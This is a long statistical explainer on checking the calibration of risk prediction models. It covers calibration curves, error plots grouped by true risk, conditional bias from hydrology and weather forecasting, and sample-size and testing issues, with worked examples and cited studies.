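Analysts use two kinds of interval. A confidence interval around the observed frequency shows which true frequencies are plausible. A consistency bar around the predicted risk shows which observed frequencies a calibrated model could easily produce. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced a resampling method for drawing consistency bars.

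Suppose an analyst checks Model B on 10,000 random cases. Of these, 100 have the sign, and 45 of those 100 have the outcome. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 55%, and the consistency bar around the prediction of 25% runs from about 17% to 34%, so either one shows that the prediction is too low. With 1,000 random cases, only about ten would have the sign, and the consistency bar would run from 0% to 50%. Four or five events out of ten would then be consistent with a prediction of 25%.

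A calibration plot should show the number of cases at each risk level, because a curve that touches the diagonal at the top may be based on 1,000 cases or three. For screening, confidence intervals are more useful than these counts, because the programme needs to know whether the true frequency could be on the other side of its threshold.

### Log-odds axes

When the outcome is rare, most predictions fall in the bottom left corner of an ordinary plot. Log-odds axes spread them out, so that the distance from 0.1% to 1% is about the same as from 1% to 10%. These axes help if a programme treats 3% as high risk, or if the highest predictions are between 95% and 99.9%. They do little for Model B, because log-odds are nearly linear in probability between about 20% and 80%.

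These axes have two drawbacks. First, if none or all of the cases in a group had the outcome, the group's observed log-odds are infinite, and it can't be plotted unless the analyst merges it with another group. Second, trivial errors can look serious. Predicting 0.01% when the true risk is 0.1% is an error of 2.3 on the log-odds scale, while Model B's error at the top is only 0.9.

### What the summary figures hide

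Several other measures often accompany the calibration slope and ECE. The calibration intercept is the shift in log-odds that would correct the average prediction if the slope were fixed at 1; a positive value means the model underestimates risk on average. The integrated calibration index, or ICI, is the average absolute gap between the predictions and a smooth calibration curve, so it is an ECE without groups. E90 is the 90th percentile of these gaps, and Emax is the largest gap anywhere on the curve. If the true calibration curve were known, Model B would have the following values.

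| Summary | Model B | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1.35 | 1 |
| ECE | 0.004 | 0 |
| ICI | 0.004 | 0 |
| E90 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Emax | 0.20 | 0 |

The intercept is zero because Model B predicts the right total. E90 is even smaller than the average error because 99% of cases have an error of only 0.2 points. E90 therefore does not reflect the larger errors in the remaining 1%, even though it sounds like a measure of the worst cases.

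The slope detects the miscalibration in Model B but would miss it in some other models. Suppose that a model predicts 1% for 94,000 cases, 10% for 5,000 and 40% for 1,000, and that the observed frequencies are 1.08%, 6.5% and 50%. The model predicts 75 too few events in the lowest group, 175 too many in the middle group and 100 too few in the highest. These errors cancel when added together, and also when each is first multiplied by the log-odds of its prediction, so the logistic regression used to estimate the slope gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Yet the model underestimates its highest risks by 10 percentage points.

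Emax, the largest gap between the calibration curve and perfect calibration, would reveal both problems if the curve were known exactly. In a real sample, the largest gap is usually where there are the fewest cases. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but in a validation sample with ten flagged cases, the observed frequency among them would differ from the predicted 45% by 13 points on average.

### The upward bias of ECE and ICI

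Noise also inflates the averages. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, trace this to the absolute value in the formula. An estimated gap may be too high or too low, but taking its absolute value turns negative gaps into positive ones, an effect they call folding. If the true gap is $e$ and the estimate has a normal distribution with standard error $\sigma$, the expected absolute gap is

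$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; e^{-e^2/2\sigma^2} + e\left[2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{e}{\sigma}\right) - 1\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution (and the first $e$ in the exponential term is the usual constant 2.718). When the true gap is zero, this equals about $0.8\sigma$. In one of their illustrations, a true gap of 0.010 has an expected estimate of 0.025, while a gap of 0.045 has one of 0.047, because almost none of its distribution lies below zero.

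In the example, the effect would give the perfectly calibrated Model A an average ECE of about 0.004 with 1,000 validation cases, the same as Model B's true ECE. Folding also makes small subgroups look worse calibrated than large ones. The noise level is about three times as high in a group with a tenth of the cases, which can distort comparisons between ethnic groups.

Two methods correct for folding. The plug-in method treats the observed gap as the true one, calculates how much folding would add to it, and subtracts that amount. This tends to remove too little, because folding adds most to gaps near zero and the observed gap is already too large. The inversion method finds the true gap that would produce the observed one on average, and sets it to zero if the observed gap is smaller than noise alone would produce. Analysts can apply either method separately at each point or to the curve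 as a whole. When applied to the whole curve, inversion multiplies all the gaps by one common factor.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested the corrections on simulated validation samples of 250 to 4,000 people. When the prediction model was the true model, and the true ICI was therefore zero, the uncorrected loess estimate averaged 0.0245. The pointwise plug-in method reduced this to 0.0180 and global inversion to 0.0083. For miscalibrated models, global inversion cut the average bias from 0.0087 to 0.0024, but the typical error in a single estimate barely changed, from 0.0127 to 0.0124. With a different smoother, global inversion increased that error by 10%.

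They also used records of 40,830 heart attack patients. A model developed on 8,830 of them had an average ICI of 0.0130 in validation samples of 500 and 0.0044 in samples of 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 0.0120 in the smaller samples. Global inversion gave 0.0067 and 0.0039, which are closer together but still depend somewhat on sample size.

These corrections make the averages fairer but no more sensitive to the top 1%. They also rely on the smooth curve and its standard errors, and smoothing is less reliable near the ends of the range. For the flagged group, the simplest solution is to report the signed gap with its confidence interval. Folding does not affect this gap, and its sign shows whether the model underestimates the risk.

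### How many cases the top group needs

To estimate a frequency $f$ to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, f(1-f)}{d^2}$$

cases in the group. For a frequency of 45% and a margin of 5 points, this is $3.84 \times 0.2475 / 0.0025 \approx 380$. If the model flags 1% of the population, a random sample has to contain about 38,000 cases to supply them.

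| Random validation cases | Flagged cases expected | Margin around 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | ±31 points |
| 4,900 | 49 | ±14 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 38,000 | 380 | ±5 points |
| 238,000 | 2,380 | ±2 points |

The second row corresponds to the common rule of thumb that a validation sample should contain at least 100 events. Ebrahim used this rule to size the simulated validation sets. A sample that size may be enough to check the average prediction, but in the example only 22 of the 100 events would be in the flagged group.

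Detecting a large error takes fewer cases than measuring its size. If the true risk is 45% and the model predicts 25%, about 50 flagged cases, or 5,000 random ones, give an 80% chance of showing that the prediction is too low. If the model predicts 40% and the true risk is still 45%, the same chance requires about 760 flagged cases, or 76,000 random ones.

The precision required of the estimate depends on the decision. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that account for uncertainty, before the study, about the model's performance. In a case study on hospital patients with COVID-19, judging the model's net benefit required a considerably smaller sample than measuring calibration precisely. Similarly, a programme with a threshold of 20% does not need an estimate precise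 enough to distinguish a frequency of 40% among flagged cases from one of 50%.

Even very large cohorts have few people at the highest predicted risks. The dementia score ITU-DESC was tested on 50,041 held-out people, 1,138 of whom developed dementia. Its loess curve closely followed the diagonal, and its intercept and slope were close to 0 and 1. But *ITU-DESC* warns that the curve was less certain at high predicted risks because few participants had them. The model's final adjustment by isotonic regression was also prone to overfitting in that range. The top 1% of the test set is about 500 people, which gives a margin of error of at most 4.4 percentage points. The top 0.1% is 50 people, for whom the margin could be 14 points.

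### Sampling by predicted risk

Random sampling is wasteful when predictions are easy to produce but outcomes are hard to collect, for instance when somebody has to read each patient's file. The analyst can instead run the model on the whole population and then collect outcomes mainly for cases with high predictions. In the example, the analyst could collect outcomes for 380 of the 1,000 flagged cases and 1,000 of the other 99,000. This takes 1,380 outcomes instead of 38,000 and gives the same 5-point margin of error for the flagged cases.

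The sample is no longer representative. We would expect 171 events among the flagged cases and 16 among the others, a raw event rate of 13.6% in a population where the rate is 2.04%. To correct this, the analyst weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. A flagged case counts as $1{,}000/380 = 2.63$ cases and any other case as 99. The weighted total is $171 \times 2.63 + 16.06 \times 99 \approx 2{,}040$ events, which matches the population total. The same weights apply to the ECE, the Brier score and the calibration slope. The event rate within the flagged group can be computed without weights, provided that every flagged case had the same chance of selection.

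This saving makes estimates for the lower range less precise. The margin around the overall event rate is now 0.8 points, compared with 0.14 for 38,000 random cases, and one additional event among the unflagged cases adds 99 to the estimated number of events. A programme that also wants to know how many events it misses below the threshold should therefore collect more outcomes there. Selection can depend on the predicted risk but not on the outcome, and every case must have some chance of selection.

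### Formal tests

A calibration test checks whether chance could explain the differences between predictions and outcomes. The best-known, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, compares predicted and observed events in ten groups of equal size. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, explain that it has fallen out of favour because its result depends on the number of groups and does not show the direction of the error. The dilution described above also affects this test if the flagged cases make up only part of the top group.

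The Cox test checks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. It is the most powerful test when the error is a straight line on the log-odds scale, such as when a model's predictions are uniformly too extreme. It would be almost useless for the three-group model above, however large the sample, because that model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau propose a test that doesn't require grouping the cases. It sorts them by predicted risk and keeps a running total of outcomes minus predictions. For a calibrated model, the total wanders randomly around zero, like Brownian motion. One part of the test checks where the total ends, which shows whether the predictions are right on average, and the other checks how far it strays on the way. In their simulations, this "bridge" test was usually less powerful than the likelihood-ratio form of the Cox test for straight-line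 errors, but the Cox test could do poorly when the error was curved.

Ebrahim compared 11 tests on simulated data. Most rejected calibrated predictions about 5% of the time, as they should. When the true ICI was 0.01, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test detected the miscalibration in 35% of cases. The Cox test, the GiViTI calibration belt and a newer test called EDGE, which checks for typical shapes of miscalibration, each detected it in 40% to 42%. The le Cessie–van Houwelingen test, which also uses the patients' characteristics, detected it in 56%. At a true ICI of 0.05, the Cox, GiViTI and EDGE tests detected about 98%, while a test of the average prediction alone detected 66%.

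Model B's ICI is below 0.005, so tests of the whole curve can easily miss an error confined to the top. In a sample of 9,000 cases, Model B's running total would fall to about −18 across the low-risk cases and return to zero across the flagged ones, which is just enough, on average, to reach the 5% critical value for the second part of the bridge test. A binomial test of the flagged group alone has an 80% chance of finding the error in a sample of 5,000. The analyst has to define that group before looking at the outcomes, because picking the worst-looking group and then testing it produces false alarms. Model A is calibrated, so it would normally pass every test that uses only predictions and outcomes, even though it underestimates the risk of every case with a true risk of 60%.

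## Plotting squared error against true risk

Model A is perfectly calibrated but underestimates every case with a true risk of 60%. The calibration curve can't show this because it groups cases by predicted risk. It groups the 700 high-risk cases that have the sign with 300 cases whose true risk is 10%, and the 300 high-risk cases without the sign with 98,700 lower-risk cases. A plot of error by true risk (an error plot) groups cases by true risk instead.

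### Drawing the error plot

For the cases at each level of true risk, the analyst computes the mean prediction and the mean squared difference between predicted and true risk. Plotting both against true risk gives two lines.

Of the 1,000 cases at 60%, Model A gives 700 a prediction of 45% and 300 a prediction of 1.606%. Their mean prediction is $0.7 \times 0.45 + 0.3 \times 0.01606 \approx 0.32$, and their mean squared error is

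$$0.7\,(0.45 - 0.60)^2 + 0.3\,(0.01606 - 0.60)^2 \approx 0.118.$$

The table gives the same figures for all three levels. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it is in percentage points.

| True risk | Cases | Mean prediction | Mean squared error | Typical error | Share of total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94,000 | 1.6% | 0.00004 | 0.6 points | 1.8% |
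| 10% | 5,000 | 4.2% | 0.014 | 12 points | 36.5% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 32% | 0.118 | 34 points | 61.7% |

The highest-risk 1% of cases carry about 62% of the total squared error of a perfectly calibrated model.

The line of mean predictions is easy to confuse with a calibration curve because both compare predictions with risks and have a diagonal. Their axes are swapped, so underestimates lie above the diagonal on a calibration curve but below it on the error plot.

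The squared error at a given true risk $r$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-q)^2 \mid q=r\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[p \mid q=r] - r\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p \mid q=r).$$

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from the average shortfall. The second is the variance of the predictions among cases with the same true risk. (In machine learning, "variance" often means how much retraining a model on new data changes its predictions, but here the model is fixed.) For the 60% cases, the squared bias is 0.079 and the variance is 0.040. For the 10% cases, the squared bias is 0.003 and the variance is 0.011, so most of the error comes from predictions that are far too high for some cases and too low for the rest. The error plot needs both lines because the mean prediction for the 10% cases, 4.2%, is only 6 points below the true risk, yet none of those cases has a prediction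 within 8 points of 10%.

### Why the best available prediction falls short

Model A's shortfall isn't a mistake in how somebody fitted it. No model that sees only the warning sign could have a lower squared error. Among the cases for which the model receives the same information $x$, the expected squared error of a prediction $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-q)^2 \mid x\bigr] = \bigl(p - \mathbb{E}[q \mid x]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(q \mid x).$$

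The prediction $p$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $p = \mathbb{E}[q \mid x]$. The best prediction is therefore the average true risk of all cases with the same inputs $x$. For cases with the sign, this is $0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 45\%$.

The best prediction for a case is the average true risk among cases with the same information, so it can't exceed the highest true risk in the population. If that highest risk is 60%, the prediction reaches 60% only when the case's information rules out any lower risk. The mean prediction for the highest-risk cases is therefore too low unless the model can identify them perfectly. By the same argument, the mean prediction for the lowest-risk cases is too high. Model A predicts 280 too few events among the cases at 60% and 290 too few among those at 10%. These shortfalls are offset by 570 extra predicted events among the 94,000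 cases at 1%, an excess of only 0.6 percentage points per case.

The law of total variance measures how much the best predictions $p^*$ are compressed:

$$\operatorname{Var}(q) = \operatorname{Var}(p^*) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(q \mid x)\bigr].$$

In the example, this is $0.00378 = 0.00186 + 0.00191$, up to rounding. The last term is the variation in true risk that the model doesn't capture, and it equals Model A's mean squared error over the whole population. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on combining ratings from several language models, uses the same law to prove that extra information never worsens the best achievable expected Brier score.

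The compression also explains how the two plots can disagree about the same 100,000 cases. Fitting a straight line to true risk as a function of Model A's predictions gives a slope of exactly 1, as calibration requires. Fitting the predictions as a function of true risk gives a slope of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p^*, q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)} \approx 0.49,$$

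because the covariance of a best prediction with the true risk equals the variance of the prediction. For a model that makes the best use of its information, this slope is the share of the variation in true risk that the information captures.

The same thing happens when analysts select cases by what eventually occurred. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove it for weather forecasts in *Beyond the record*. They illustrate their scoring method with a forecast in which the temperature is normally distributed around 41°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. If that distribution is right, 41°C is the ideal single-number forecast. But the average temperature is 41.3°C on days hotter than 40°C, 42.5°C on days hotter than 42°C, and 43.4°C on days hotter than 43°C, so the same forecast appears to be too low by 0.3, 1.5 and 2.4 degrees respectively.

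Van Velthoven and colleagues add that when the forecast information is fixed, the shortfall never shrinks as the cutoff rises, but that a real curve may go up and down because real data pool many places and forecast situations. Still, a growing shortfall isn't enough to show that a model can't predict extremes. This matters in a dispute over AI weather forecasts, which a later section covers.

Rainfall maps offer a more intuitive explanation. In *Improving Analysis of Heavy-to-Extreme Precipitation using Conditional Bias-Penalized Optimal Estimation*, Siddique, Seo and colleagues discuss how methods that estimate rainfall between gauges by minimising overall error often severely underestimate heavy rain and overestimate light rain. Light and moderate rain is frequent and covers large areas, so the overall error is lowest when the estimates fit it, even if they fit the rare heavy falls poorly.

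### Type-I and Type-II conditional bias

Forecasters have been able to group results by forecast or by outcome since at least 1884, when John Park Finley evaluated 2,803 tornado forecasts. James Brown's *ensemble verification concepts and requirements* (2015), a set of training slides for the US National Weather Service, reproduces the counts. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and one occurred 28 times, so the success rate grouped by forecast is 28%. He had forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, so the rate grouped by outcome is 55%. If he had never forecast a tornado, he would have been right 98% of the time, more often than with his actual forecasts.

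A century later, Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, described both groupings as ways of splitting up one joint distribution of forecasts $f$ and observations $o$:

$$P(f, o) = P(o \mid f)\,P(f) = P(f \mid o)\,P(o).$$

They called the first split the calibration–refinement factorization and the second the likelihood–base rate factorization. A calibration curve plots $P(o \mid f)$, while $P(f \mid o)$ describes discrimination. Barbara Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, gives an example of discrimination from short-term forecasts of aircraft icing, where the mean forecast probability was 66% when icing occurred and 37% when it did not.

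Hydrologists and meteorologists have names for the errors that each grouping reveals. Jozaghi, Nabatian and colleagues, in *Improving Multisensor Precipitation Estimation via Adaptive Conditional Bias–Penalized Merging*, define them for estimates of rainfall. With true risk in place of the true amount of rain, their definitions become

$$\text{Type-I conditional bias at } v = \mathbb{E}[q \mid p = v] - v,$$

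$$\text{Type-II conditional bias at } r = \mathbb{E}[p \mid q = r] - r.$$

Type-I bias is the average of true risk minus predicted risk among cases with the same prediction, and Type-II bias is the average of predicted risk minus true risk among cases with the same true risk. An underestimate therefore makes Type-I bias positive and Type-II bias negative. Model A has no Type-I bias, but its Type-II bias is −28 points at a true risk of 60%. Model B has a Type-I bias of +20 points where it predicts 25%, and a Type-II bias of −42 points at a true risk of 60%.

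The names Type-I and Type-II bias echo the two types of error in hypothesis testing. The conference abstract *Improving Hydrologic Forecasting Using Ensemble Conditional Bias-Penalized Kalman Filter* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2018) associates Type-I bias with detecting something that isn't there and Type-II bias with failing to detect something that is. The analogy is loose for risk predictions. Model B's Type-I bias makes its highest predictions too low, so at a 30% threshold this bias leads to missed cases rather than false alarms.

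### Why recalibration corrects only Type-I bias

Both hydrology papers state that calibration can reduce Type-I bias but not Type-II bias. This is because recalibration replaces each prediction $p$ with a new number $g(p)$, so cases that had the same prediction still do afterwards. Recalibration can't separate cases with the sign whose true risk is 60% from those whose true risk is 10%, or find the high-risk cases without the sign.

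Recalibrating Model B turns it into Model A. This raises the mean prediction for the 60% cases from 18% to 32% and lowers their mean squared error from 0.187 to 0.118. Recalibration can therefore reduce Type-II bias to the extent that Type-I bias caused it, but the mean prediction for these cases is still 28 points too low. The error for the 10% cases rises from 0.008 to 0.014, because 300 of them have the sign and their predictions rise too.

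A programme could go further and raise the 45% prediction until the mean prediction for the 60% cases was correct. It would have to predict 85% for a group in which 45% have the outcome, which would remove the Type-II bias at the top but create a Type-I bias of −40 points. Mean squared error would rise even for the 60% cases, from 0.118 to 0.146, because the predictions for cases with and without the sign would be further apart.

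The same trade-off exists for rainfall forecasts. *Improving Operational Ensemble Streamflow Forecasting with Conditional Bias-Penalized Post-Processing of Precipitation Forecast* (2025) notes that the ensembles US forecasters use are unbiased overall but tend to underforecast heavy rain considerably. For a prediction that multiplies a signal by a constant $\lambda$, where the signal and the rainfall are standardised and have correlation $\rho$, it gives the mean squared error as $\lambda^2 - 2\lambda\rho + 1$. The error is lowest at $\lambda = \rho$, the ordinary least-squares solution, where it equals $1 - \rho^2$. The Type-II bias disappears at $\lambda = 1/\rho$, where the error is $1/\rho^2 - 1$, larger by a factor of $1/\rho^2$. With a correlation of 0.7, removing the Type-II bias roughly doubles the mean squared error. Hydrologists sometimes accept part of this increase in error by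 penalising Type-II bias during training, which a later section covers.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected Brier score into three terms: outcome noise, information hidden by the score, and mapping error. Recalibration changes only mapping error, which is the squared gap between the prediction and the observed frequency at that prediction.

| Part of the expected Brier score | Model A | Model B |
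|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise | 0.0162 | 0.0162 |
| Hidden information | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| Mapping error | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Total | 0.0181 | 0.0185 |

In their example, a language model reports 90% confidence in every answer, but only 80% of its answers are right. The wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 80% removes all the mapping error and cuts the expected score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is entirely hidden information, because anyone who could recognise the conversion questions would know which answers were wrong.

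Whether Type-II bias matters depends on what the predictions are for. If a programme knows only whether a case has the sign, 45% is the right number to base a decision on, and raising it to 85% would lead to needless interventions. Jozaghi and colleagues accept that this kind of bias may be harmless when people use a regression to predict the same quantity again from new observations of the same kind. They are concerned because other models take rainfall estimates as inputs and treat them as the actual amount of rain. For a screening programme, Type-II bias at the highest true risks indicates how much it might gain from better information. At a threshold of 50%, Model A selects nobody and has a net benefit of zero, while a programme that knew every true risk would select the 1,000 cases at 60% and gain a net benefit of 200 per 100,000 cases.

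### The top tenth of river flows

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, measured how much the choice of grouping matters on real data, using predictions of daily streamflow in 269 unregulated catchments in western Canada. They trained ten neural networks to predict streamflow from rainfall, temperature and landscape features, and averaged their outputs to get the prediction. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. They were trained on data from 1980 to 2005 and tested on 877,729 catchment-days from 2013 to 2022.

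They divided the test days in each catchment into tenths, once by observed flow and once by predicted flow, and computed the mean shortfall (observed minus predicted flow) in each tenth. The shortfall is in millimetres per day, the depth of water if the day's flow were spread over the whole catchment. A negative shortfall means that the predictions were too high on average.

| Tenth of days | Mean shortfall, grouped by observed flow | Mean shortfall, grouped by predicted flow |
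|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.096 | −0.010 |
| Sixth | −0.172 | −0.031 |
| Ninth | −0.083 | +0.072 |
| Highest | +1.304 | +0.250 |

The predictions and observations are the same in both columns, but the shortfall in the top tenth is five times as large when observed flow defines the groups. Gallant and Wilson explain that days enter the top tenth of observed flows partly because their flow exceeded the prediction, so this group contains too many underpredicted days. They treat the 0.250, which is the Type-I bias, as the genuine conditional bias. Adding 0.25 mm to the highest predictions would remove it on average. The other 1.05 mm would remain, because the model can't identify in advance which days will exceed their predictions.

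Part of the 1.304 comes from measurement error rather than missing information about the river. Measurements of high flows are typically off by 10% to 20%, and days with measurements that are too high are more likely to enter the top tenth. The study still gives a sense of scale. An analyst who used the first column as the correction would add about five times too much to the highest predictions.

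In the top tenth of predicted flows, the errors were 4.3 times as widely spread as the differences between the ten models implied, so those differences weren't a substitute for knowing the true values. Errors that all ten models share don't show up as differences between them.

### Where the true risks come from

A risk model predicts a probability, but a patient's outcome is only a 0 or a 1, so an error plot needs true risks from somewhere else. There are four main sources.

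In a full simulation, the analyst specifies the population and its true risks, as in the example of 100,000 cases. The true risks are known exactly, but the analyst also chooses how much of the risk is hidden from the model, and this determines the shortfall. The plot shows what would happen if the assumptions were right, which is useful for comparing methods but much less useful for estimating how far a hospital's model falls short. Simulations can also test whether a method detects hidden variation. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) mixes items whose true probability is near 50% with items whose true probability is near 0 or 100%. In its clinical example, referring a borderline patient to specialists helps only if the patient's true risk is far from 50%, so a calibrated prediction of 50% isn't enough to decide whom to refer.

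One compromise is to simulate outcomes on real patients' data. The analyst fits a flexible model to real records, treats its predictions as the true risks, and draws new outcomes from them at random. The patients keep their real combinations of age, illness and test results. However, the fitted model predicts from incomplete information, so its risks vary less than the real ones did, for the reason derived above, and the simulated population will tend to have too few cases at very high risk. The new true risks also depend only on what is in the records, so the analyst has to withhold some columns from the model under test to imitate missing information. The test is also too easy if that model has the same form as the one that generated the outcomes.

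Repeated sampling works when the same case can be run many times, as with a language model that produces different responses to one prompt. The share of runs with the harmful outcome estimates the true risk without any assumption about where the risk comes from. Sampling noise in this estimate is largest relative to the risk when the outcome is rare.

Even two runs per case give some information about differences in risk. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent outcomes of the same case, the chance that both are 1 is $q^2$. If the 1,000 cases with the warning sign could run twice and each had a true risk of 45%, about 203 would have the outcome both times. With the actual mixture of 60% and 10% cases, the expected number is 255. The excess shows that Model A gives the same prediction to cases with different risks. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* builds on this idea and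 fits its correction to 20,000 such pairs.

Expert ratings, such as the physicians' urgency levels in the triage studies, are often the only option for events that nobody can simulate or repeat. These ratings are judgments, so the analyst should first check them against outcomes where possible. For example, about 60% of the cases that experts put at 60% should have the outcome. Averaging several independent raters reduces the noise but leaves any error they share. If the experts read the same file as the model, their ratings also miss any information the file lacks, and the plot will understate the shortfall.

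With any of these sources, the plot depends on what information counts towards the true risk. If only the warning sign counts, Model A has no error. If everything that determines the outcome counts, the true risk is always 0 or 100%. Model A's mean prediction for the cases that have the outcome is 11%, so it would appear to underestimate their risk by an average of 89 percentage points. An error plot should therefore be labelled with the information its true risks include.

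### How noise in the reference creates a false pattern

If the reference is only an estimate of the true risk, grouping by it makes even a perfect model appear to underestimate high risks. Suppose a model predicts every true risk in the example exactly, and an analyst estimates the true risks by running each case ten times. We expect about 1,370 cases to have the outcome in exactly two runs, which gives them an estimated risk of 20%. About 390 of these cases have a true risk of 1% and 970 have a true risk of 10%, but they had the outcome more often than usual. The mean true risk of the whole group is 7.8%, and the model's mean prediction is the same. We expect another 382 cases to have the outcome in seven or more runs. Their mean estimated risk is 76%, but practically all of them have a true risk of 60%, so the perfect model appears to underestimate their risk by 16 percentage points.

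This is the same selection effect as in the weather and river examples, except that here nothing is wrong with the model's information. Noise also adds $q(1-q)/m$ to the squared error on average, where $m$ is the number of runs per case. For a 60% case run ten times, that is 0.024. Both effects shrink as the number of runs grows, and a later section covers how many runs a language model needs.

One remedy is to form the groups using half of the runs and estimate the mean true risk in each group from the other half. Chance variation in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so a perfect model lies on the diagonal on average. The groups still mix different levels of true risk, which blurs the plot but no longer biases it toward underestimation. Two independent runs that played no part in the grouping also give an unbiased estimate of the squared error, because the product $(p - y_1)(p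 - y_2)$ has an expected value of $(p-q)^2$.

Splitting doesn't help with errors that repeat every time, such as those of a biased measuring instrument. Van Velthoven and colleagues show how much such errors can matter. They checked two-day temperature forecasts for 2020 against two reference datasets, ERA5 and HRES-fc0. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model, and HRES-fc0 is the starting state of the European weather centre's high-resolution forecast (HRES). ERA5 contained 7,754 instances of heat beyond the historical record and HRES-fc0 contained 4,102, but only 2,548 appeared in both.

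The choice of reference reversed the ranking of the forecasts. On the heat records in ERA5, the AI model GraphCast had a typical error of 1.42°C when measured against ERA5, compared with 2.27°C for HRES. Measured against HRES-fc0 on the same cases, GraphCast's error was 1.40°C and HRES's was 0.87°C. GraphCast's forecasts start from ERA5 and HRES's start from HRES-fc0, so each had the lower error when measured against its own starting data. Expert ratings carry a similar risk if the model learned from the same experts, because the model and the ratings then share the same mistakes.

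### Reading the two plots together

Neither plot is enough on its own. A model whose calibration curve is off the diagonal can be at least as good as one whose curve is on it. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) constructs a slightly miscalibrated rain forecast that is at least as good, for every possible decision, as a perfectly calibrated forecast that always reports the average. Likewise, at every threshold in the example population, Model B's net benefit is at least as high as that of predicting 2.04% for everybody.

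The error plot can also mislead an analyst who looks only at the highest-risk cases. Model C, which predicts 70% for cases with the sign, has a mean squared error of 0.109 among cases with a true risk of 60%, lower than Model A's 0.118. It achieves this by exaggerating the risk, and its error among cases with a true risk of 10% is 0.028, twice Model A's. A later section covers scores that don't reward this exaggeration.

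The table assumes a reference accurate enough that the pattern on the error plot is real.

| Calibration curve at high predicted risk | Error plot at high true risk | Meaning | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the diagonal | Mean prediction close to the true risk, small squared error | The model can identify the high-risk cases | Predictions equal to the true risks | Nothing |
| On the diagonal | Mean prediction too low, large squared error | High-risk cases share predictions with lower-risk ones | Model A; 2.04% for everybody | Look for information that the model lacks or doesn't use; recalibration won't help |
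| Above the diagonal | Predictions too low by about the same amount in every case | The model separates the high-risk cases but gives them the wrong number | 40% for every 60% case and for no others | Recalibrate |
| Above the diagonal | Mean prediction too low, predictions widely spread | The numbers are too low and information is missing | Model B | Recalibrate, then redraw the error plot to see what remains |
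| Below the diagonal | Mean prediction close to the true risk, predictions widely spread | Exaggeration is covering up missing information | Model A with its 45% raised to 85% | Recalibrate, and expect the shortfall to reappear |

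## Finding out why the highest risks are underestimated

The two plots can show that predictions for the highest-risk cases are too low, but several causes that need different remedies produce similar plots. Recalibration can't supply missing information, and it does harm if the outcome records are wrong. An analyst should confirm the direction of the error before looking for a cause, because many models' highest predictions are too high.

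### Errors in both directions

Overfitting makes a model's highest predictions too high, the opposite of the error in Model B, which predicts 25% for cases with a 45% risk. A model that is too complex for its training data treats chance patterns as real ones. If several people with an unusual combination of features happened to fall ill in the training sample, the model predicts a high risk for everyone with that combination, but most new people who have it are at more ordinary risk. The calibration slope then falls below 1. *Calibration* lists the usual causes of overfitting: too many candidate predictors, choosing predictors by statistical significance, and very flexible algorithms such as neural networks.

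A model for gestational diabetes (diabetes that begins in pregnancy) shows the pattern, but the evidence is weak. In *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques*, Pazaras, Siargkas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 31 predictors on 637 Greek women, 94 of whom developed the condition. They tested the best model on another 160 women, 23 of whom developed it. The calibration slope was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 1.09), so 23 events were too few to rule out a slope of 1.

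A negative calibration intercept normally means that a model overestimates risk, but Pazaras and colleagues interpret their intercept of −1.83 as a sign of underestimation. Their other figures are also consistent with overestimation. At a cut-off of 44.9%, the model flagged 18 of the 23 women who developed diabetes and about 69 of the 137 who did not. Even if the predicted risk was zero for all the women it did not flag, the average prediction for the 160 women was at least about 24%, but only 14% developed diabetes.

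A milder case comes from neurocritical care, the intensive care of people with acute brain injuries and similar conditions. Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, predicted deaths in hospital using data from the first day in intensive care. The calibration slope was 0.91 on held-out patients from the same database and 0.84 on 5,236 patients from a different one. The model slightly overpredicted deaths in the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk.

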